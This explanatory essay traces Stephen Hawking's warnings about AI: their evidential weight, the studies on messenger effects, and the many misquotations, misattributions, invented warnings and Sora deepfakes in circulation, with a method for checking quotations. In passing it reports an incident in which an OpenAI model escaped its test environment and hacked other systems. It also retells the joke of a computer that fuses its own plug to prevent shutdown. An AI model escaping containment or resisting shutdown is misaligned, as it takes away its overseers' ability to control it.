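Because Hawking gave a reason, people could argue with it. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* calls him a "much-loved genius" but sets his reputation aside. It argues that computers lack genuine understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight, and so can never match every ability of the human mind. But a machine could design a better machine without being conscious or understanding anything in the philosopher's sense, so the first two points don't defeat Hawking's argument. The point about mathematical insight might have, but it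 is hard to maintain now that AI systems prove new theorems. The paper agrees with Hawking that AI might threaten humanity, but attributes the danger to badly designed autonomous weapons.

Hawking died more than four years before ChatGPT came out, so unlike Bengio he could not weigh his argument against the systems that now worry people. The BBC line is not evidence of how close today's AI is to redesigning itself.

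In his BBC answer, Hawking also doesn't explain how being overtaken would lead to dying out. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, asks what would have to happen for a rogue AI to become a realistic extinction threat. Hawking's Reddit answers partly answer that question, but most people who quote him leave them out. A reader who wants an argument to test would do better with Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which defines its terms and answers objections.

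### Proof, a reason to listen, or a record

The quotation does not prove that AI could end the human race. Hawking had no private evidence, and his name does not make his argument any stronger.

The fact that Hawking gave a warning is better as a reason to consider it than as evidence that it is true. Nobody has time to investigate every alarming claim, so it is sensible to start with the ones taken seriously by careful people who don't stand to profit from them. No experiment seems to have tested whether Hawking's name by itself makes people listen.

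The nearest evidence is a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper Summary* that 500 American and Dutch participants each saw one of ten news items or videos, two of them about Hawking's warnings. Afterwards, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. A CNN clip about Hawking was especially effective, which one commenter attributed to his reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that most of the clip was an interview with the writer James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. Nobody saw the same item with Hawking's name removed, so the study can't show whether his reputation made the difference. The group's follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, suggested that well-known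 speakers and trusted outlets might both help, but it used the same design.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, and the fifth got no message. The content changed people's views, but the messenger affected only one of many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. The scientist was unnamed and the messages were not about extinction, but the result is a reason to doubt that scientific standing alone makes a message much more persuasive.

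In focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026, warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). When Engagious replaced the names with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, both groups found catastrophic risk more plausible. However, the firm also changed other parts of the script, and Hawking might have been more convincing than these three men, who all run AI companies. Still, campaigners in 2026 can cite such incidents, which nobody quoting Hawking in 2014 could do.

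The quotation is strongest as evidence that the worry is older than ChatGPT. For this purpose, only its date and wording matter, not Hawking's expertise. He spoke to the BBC almost eight years before ChatGPT appeared, so the fear can't have begun as a reaction to chatbots or as a way of marketing them. But Dafoe and Russell credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960, so anyone who wants to show how old the worry is could quote Wiener instead.

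## Which versions in circulation are false or altered?

The BBC line is usually quoted with the correct date and wording. Snopes (2023) checked it in May 2023, after the New York Post had revived it, and rated it correctly attributed. That rating covers only whether Hawking said the words. Most of the faulty versions of his remarks began with something he said or signed, which someone later cut, reworded or credited to the wrong person, but a few have no source.

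### Missing words and stronger verbs

Hawking's line to the BBC is usually quoted without his praise for existing AI and without the words "But I think". The shortened version is blunter than what he said, but not false. The BBC made both cuts in its written story, so anyone who copied from there got the shortened version.

Quotation sites often join sentences that the BBC printed separately. American University's collection of contemporary quotations, like ControlAI, uses an ellipsis to join the warning to the passage about AI redesigning itself. This changes little, because the two sentences were consecutive in Hawking's spoken answer and the ellipsis replaces only the clause "Once humans develop artificial intelligence". But the university's page gives no date or source, so a reader can't easily check this.

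John Oliver made a more damaging cut when he interviewed Hawking for his HBO comedy programme, in an episode that Salon (2014) dates to 15 June. Oliver read out two sentences from the 2014 article, ending with the warning that success in creating AI "might also be the last" event in human history. The subtitles to Last Week Tonight's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview* show that he left out the words that followed, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The cut turned an argument for research into a prophecy and set up Oliver's next question, about whether robots were going to destroy humanity.

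The subtitles misquote Hawking as saying that AI could "decide improvements to itself". Business Insider's *Physicist Stephen Hawking Demonstrates Perfect Comic Timing With John Oliver* has "design improvements", which makes better sense and fits the argument he made elsewhere.

Jones (2024), in *Stephen Hawking had one final warning for humanity before he died*, an article for LADbible, cut a passage from *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* in much the same way as Oliver, and both left out the part about what people could do. Jones quotes Hawking's remark that machines may one day surpass us by more than we surpass snails, and then his remark that dismissing the idea as science fiction would be a mistake. Jones punctuates these as consecutive sentences, but in the book a sentence between them says that people will need to make sure the computers have "goals aligned with ours".

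Hawking usually hedged his warnings with "could", "may" or "might", and headline writers often removed the hedge. Retail Customer Experience ran the headline *Stephen Hawking claims AI will destroy humans* (2017) above a quotation that begins "we cannot know". Price reported that Hawking told Wired he believed robots will replace humanity completely, but LADbible quotes him from that interview as saying "I fear AI may replace humans altogether". Jones's subheading says Hawking believed AI "would" end humanity, although the article quotes him accurately with "could". TechRadar kept the hedge in its headline, *Stephen Hawking warns AI could 'conceivably destroy' civilization*, and explained that he was describing possibilities, not certainties.

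### One article, four authors

The 2014 article had four authors, but within days it was being credited to Hawking alone. Alex (2014) called it "his op-ed" in a blog post of 5 May, *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence*, and Oliver introduced a quotation from it to Hawking with "you said". The Independent probably caused much of the confusion, because its headline names only Hawking and the descriptions of all four authors are at the foot of the page. ControlAI wrongly credited a passage from the article to Russell alone.

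Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the article names as one of the few places studying the problem, also credited the article to Hawking and altered its wording. The institute wrote, in quotation marks, that AI could "outsmart financial markets, out-manipulate human leaders" and develop weapons beyond our understanding. The article has "outsmarting" and "out-manipulating", and also lists "out-inventing human researchers", which the institute dropped without an ellipsis. These changes hardly affect the meaning, but anyone who searches the article for the institute's wording won't find it.

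Two well-known phrases from the article each exist in two genuine forms. Hawking and his co-authors warned of "our worst mistake ever" in the Huffington Post and "our worst mistake in history" in The Independent. The mistake they meant was dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, not building them. The Huffington Post text that Wei copied describes AI as potentially the "best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity", where The Independent has "to happen to humanity in history". An editor at one of the two outlets presumably changed the wording.

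Nothing published with the article shows who wrote which sentence, and the order of the names doesn't help, since Tegmark comes before Russell in one edition and after him in the other. It is safest to credit all four. Attribution has been harder since October 2018, because the book reprints "worst mistake ever" under Hawking's name alone. Jones cites the book for the phrase, although Hawking first published it jointly with three other people.

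### Words Hawking borrowed

In Lisbon, Hawking used Rollo Carpenter's line about AI leaving people "infinitely helped", sidelined or "conceivably destroyed". He had also used it earlier in 2017, in a video address to GMIC, a technology conference in Beijing.

Hawking says in the GMIC address that he fears "the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans", so the editors of *Brief Answers* did not need to take that sentence from the BBC reporter's paraphrase. They probably took it from the address, since the book's AI chapter also shares the address's description of the January 2015 letter as "informative but not alarmist".

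Hawking did say the "infinitely helped" line, but a writer who quotes it to show what he himself thought should mention that Carpenter composed it. The BBC's story included Carpenter among those "less gloomy" than Hawking, and he was betting that AI would be a positive force. Retail Customer Experience took its headline about AI destroying humans from Carpenter's sentence.

Quotewise, a quotation site, makes Hawking appear to raise an objection that he was answering. It credits him with a passage that begins with the question of why we worry about AI when we can always "pull the plug". The passage continues with a joke Hawking borrowed, in which people ask a computer whether there is a God. The computer replies, "There is now," and fuses the plug. In *Brief Answers*, the question is printed at the end of the AI chapter, and only the joke is Hawking's answer. Quotewise also offers to supply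 its quotations to AI assistants, so the error could easily turn up in a chatbot's reply.

Hawking presented the joke as an existing story when he told it to Oliver in 2014, beginning, "There's a story that scientists built an intelligent computer". It is usually traced to "Answer", a very short story by the American science-fiction writer Fredric Brown, which Telltale Books' *Answer* dates to September 1954. Chace reproduces the ending, which is close to Hawking's version. Engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask whether there is a God. The machine answers, "Yes, now there is a God." When one of the engineers leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

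Brown may not have been the first to tell this story. *Inventing Gods* quotes a review from 2000 in which Alwyn Scott remembered a popular joke from the days of ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. In that version the machine answers with a printed card that reads "There is now", which is Hawking's punchline, word for word. Scott was writing more than forty years after Brown's story came out, so his memory is weak evidence that the joke is older. But the lightning in the version Hawking told Oliver almost certainly goes back to Brown, because Scott's version has no lightning and nobody tries to turn the machine off.

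### Wrong speakers and wrong settings

Know Your Mobile's *100 Quotes About AI* credits Elon Musk with predicting that AI will probably be "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity", which is nearly identical to Hawking's line. Musk may have said something similar, since the idea is not unusual, but the list gives no date or source for any of its quotes.

The list also quotes Hawking as saying that the danger of AI is not machines becoming "too intelligent" but people becoming "too ignorant". It credits the same sentence to eleven other people, including Geoffrey Hinton, web inventor Tim Berners-Lee and model Miranda Kerr. Much of the list consists of four such sentences, attributed in rotation to famous people. A person or a program must have generated them to fill space. The list is risky to use because two of its three Hawking entries are real, including the BBC line, which comes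 first.

The open letters have also changed in retelling. In *Musk v. Altman*, a news article written just after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, Dworetzky writes that Musk and Sam Altman's first public act was an open letter to the US government "urging AGI regulation." The article lists Hawking among the letter's 11,000 signatories. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what Hawking called "full" AI.) The closest match is the January 2015 letter, but the Future of Life Institute drafted that letter, which asked for research, not regulation. Dworetzky was retelling Musk's legal complaint in a parody of its style, so the description may have come from Musk's lawyers.

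Jones describes the 2015 letter differently again, saying that 100 experts sent it to the United Nations to seek "stringent rules for AI". That description fits neither letter Hawking signed that year, since both had more than 100 signatories and neither asked for rules on AI in general.

Sometimes the change is a single word. In the *Director's Statement* for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, dated August 2018, Chris Paine writes that Hawking called the risks of AI "existential". There seems to be no record of Hawking using the word that way. Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat", and the BBC's story of December 2014 quotes him a few paragraphs below Hawking, which is one way the two could have been confused. Paine's summary is fair, because a threat to end the human race is existential by any definition, but the quotation marks are not justified.

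### "Final" warnings

Jones's headline refers to "one final warning", and the first quotation in the article is the BBC line, which Jones wrongly dates to 2012. Five months later, LADbible published a very similar article that corrected the year to 2014 but still mentioned the letter to the United Nations.

Hawking lived for more than three years after that interview and kept talking about AI in most of those years. In October 2025, LADbible's *Stephen Hawking's warning about AI before he died* instead used his remark to Wired about AI replacing humans altogether. That remark was later, but he spoke in Lisbon a few days after the Wired interview came out. The Lisbon speech, in which he also called himself an optimist, is probably the best candidate for his last public statement on AI.

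Calling a familiar quotation "final" makes it sound new and suggests that Hawking saved his most considered judgement for the end of his life. Headline writers could easily go from saying that he gave a warning before he died, which is true of all his warnings, to calling it his final one.

### An invented warning and AI-made videos

Parker Core Knowledge's *Revealed* describes a "forgotten warning" about AI that Hawking supposedly shared in private before his death. The page quotes him as saying, "We are creating tools we may not fully control." It attributes the story to "informed sources" and unnamed colleagues, and says he never made the warning public. It also mentions a speech at the Hollywood premiere of *The Theory of Everything* and an address to the European Parliament, without a link or a precise date for either. The link for further information at the end is an unfilled placeholder,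 "[Relevant Sources Link]".

Dyverse's *Revealed*, on an unrelated site, has the same text, including the placeholder, and Appcentric's *Revealed*, on a third site, opens with the same words. In the first two, long strings of links to articles on subjects such as eye creams and Microsoft software interrupt the text. This suggests that someone mass-produced the pages to attract search traffic. The quotation is believable because it resembles things Hawking did say, but three copies of one unsourced page are no better evidence than one.

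Another kind of fake spread in October 2025, when people made videos of Hawking with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Christian's *People Are Making Sora 2 Videos of Stephen Hawking Being Horribly Brutalized* describes clips in which wrestlers knock him to the ground, a cage fighter punches him, a bull tramples him and a crocodile drags him into a river. In another, he crashes his wheelchair on a skateboard ramp. Christian reports no speech in the videos except the announcers'.

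None of the clips in these reports shows Hawking talking about AI, so although they were cruel, they did not add to the false quotations in circulation. Other dead celebrities were given invented lines. Tangermann's *People Are Using OpenAI's Sora to Mock the Dead* describes Albert Einstein discussing a designer handbag and the children's television presenter Fred Rogers swearing at his crew. It also reports that tools for removing Sora's watermark were easy to find. Hawking would be easy to fake in this way because his public voice was already computer-generated. A video of him warning about AI therefore needs to be traced to a dated original just as much as a written quotation does.

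### How to check a quotation

*AI or Illusion?* (Tiwari, 2025), an opinion piece for Entrepreneur India, opens with Hawking's warning that creating AI could be the biggest event in "the history of our civilization", and could also be the last. The warning is a good test case because at least four similar versions exist.

| Date | Occasion | The event | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2014 | The 2014 article, with three co-authors | "would be the biggest event in human history" | "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks" |
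| June 2014 | Oliver, quoting the article to Hawking | The same | "might also be the last" |
| 2017 | GMIC address | "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation" | "could also be the last unless we learn how to avoid the risks" |
| November 2017 | Lisbon speech | "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilization" | The possibility that it might be the worst instead, then "We just don't know" |

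1. Search for the most distinctive phrase, in British and American spelling, and look for a transcript, recording or dated report from Hawking's lifetime. Here the phrase is "the history of our civilisation", and it leads to the GMIC address. If nothing turns up from before March 2018, try *Brief Answers*, and if it isn't there either, treat the quotation as unverified.
2. Find out whether anyone else wrote or said it first. The idea comes from the article with four authors, but Tiwari's wording matches what Hawking said at GMIC, so it is right to credit him alone. He reused a good deal of his 2016 Cambridge speech in that address, so the sentence may be a year older.
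3. Compare the two versions word for word, especially the verbs and the end of the sentence. Tiwari keeps both uses of "could" and the clause that Oliver cut. The only differences are the spelling and a missing "In short".
4. Read what comes before and after. Hawking had just said that AI might help to undo some of the damage done by industrialisation, and he later called himself "at heart an optimist". Tiwari's readers see none of this.
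5. Ask what the writer is using the quotation to show. Tiwari says the warning feels "more relevant than ever" because AI-generated content is flooding the internet and confusing audiences. Hawking was talking about the possible end of civilisation. The words are his, but convincing fakes don't show that he was right.
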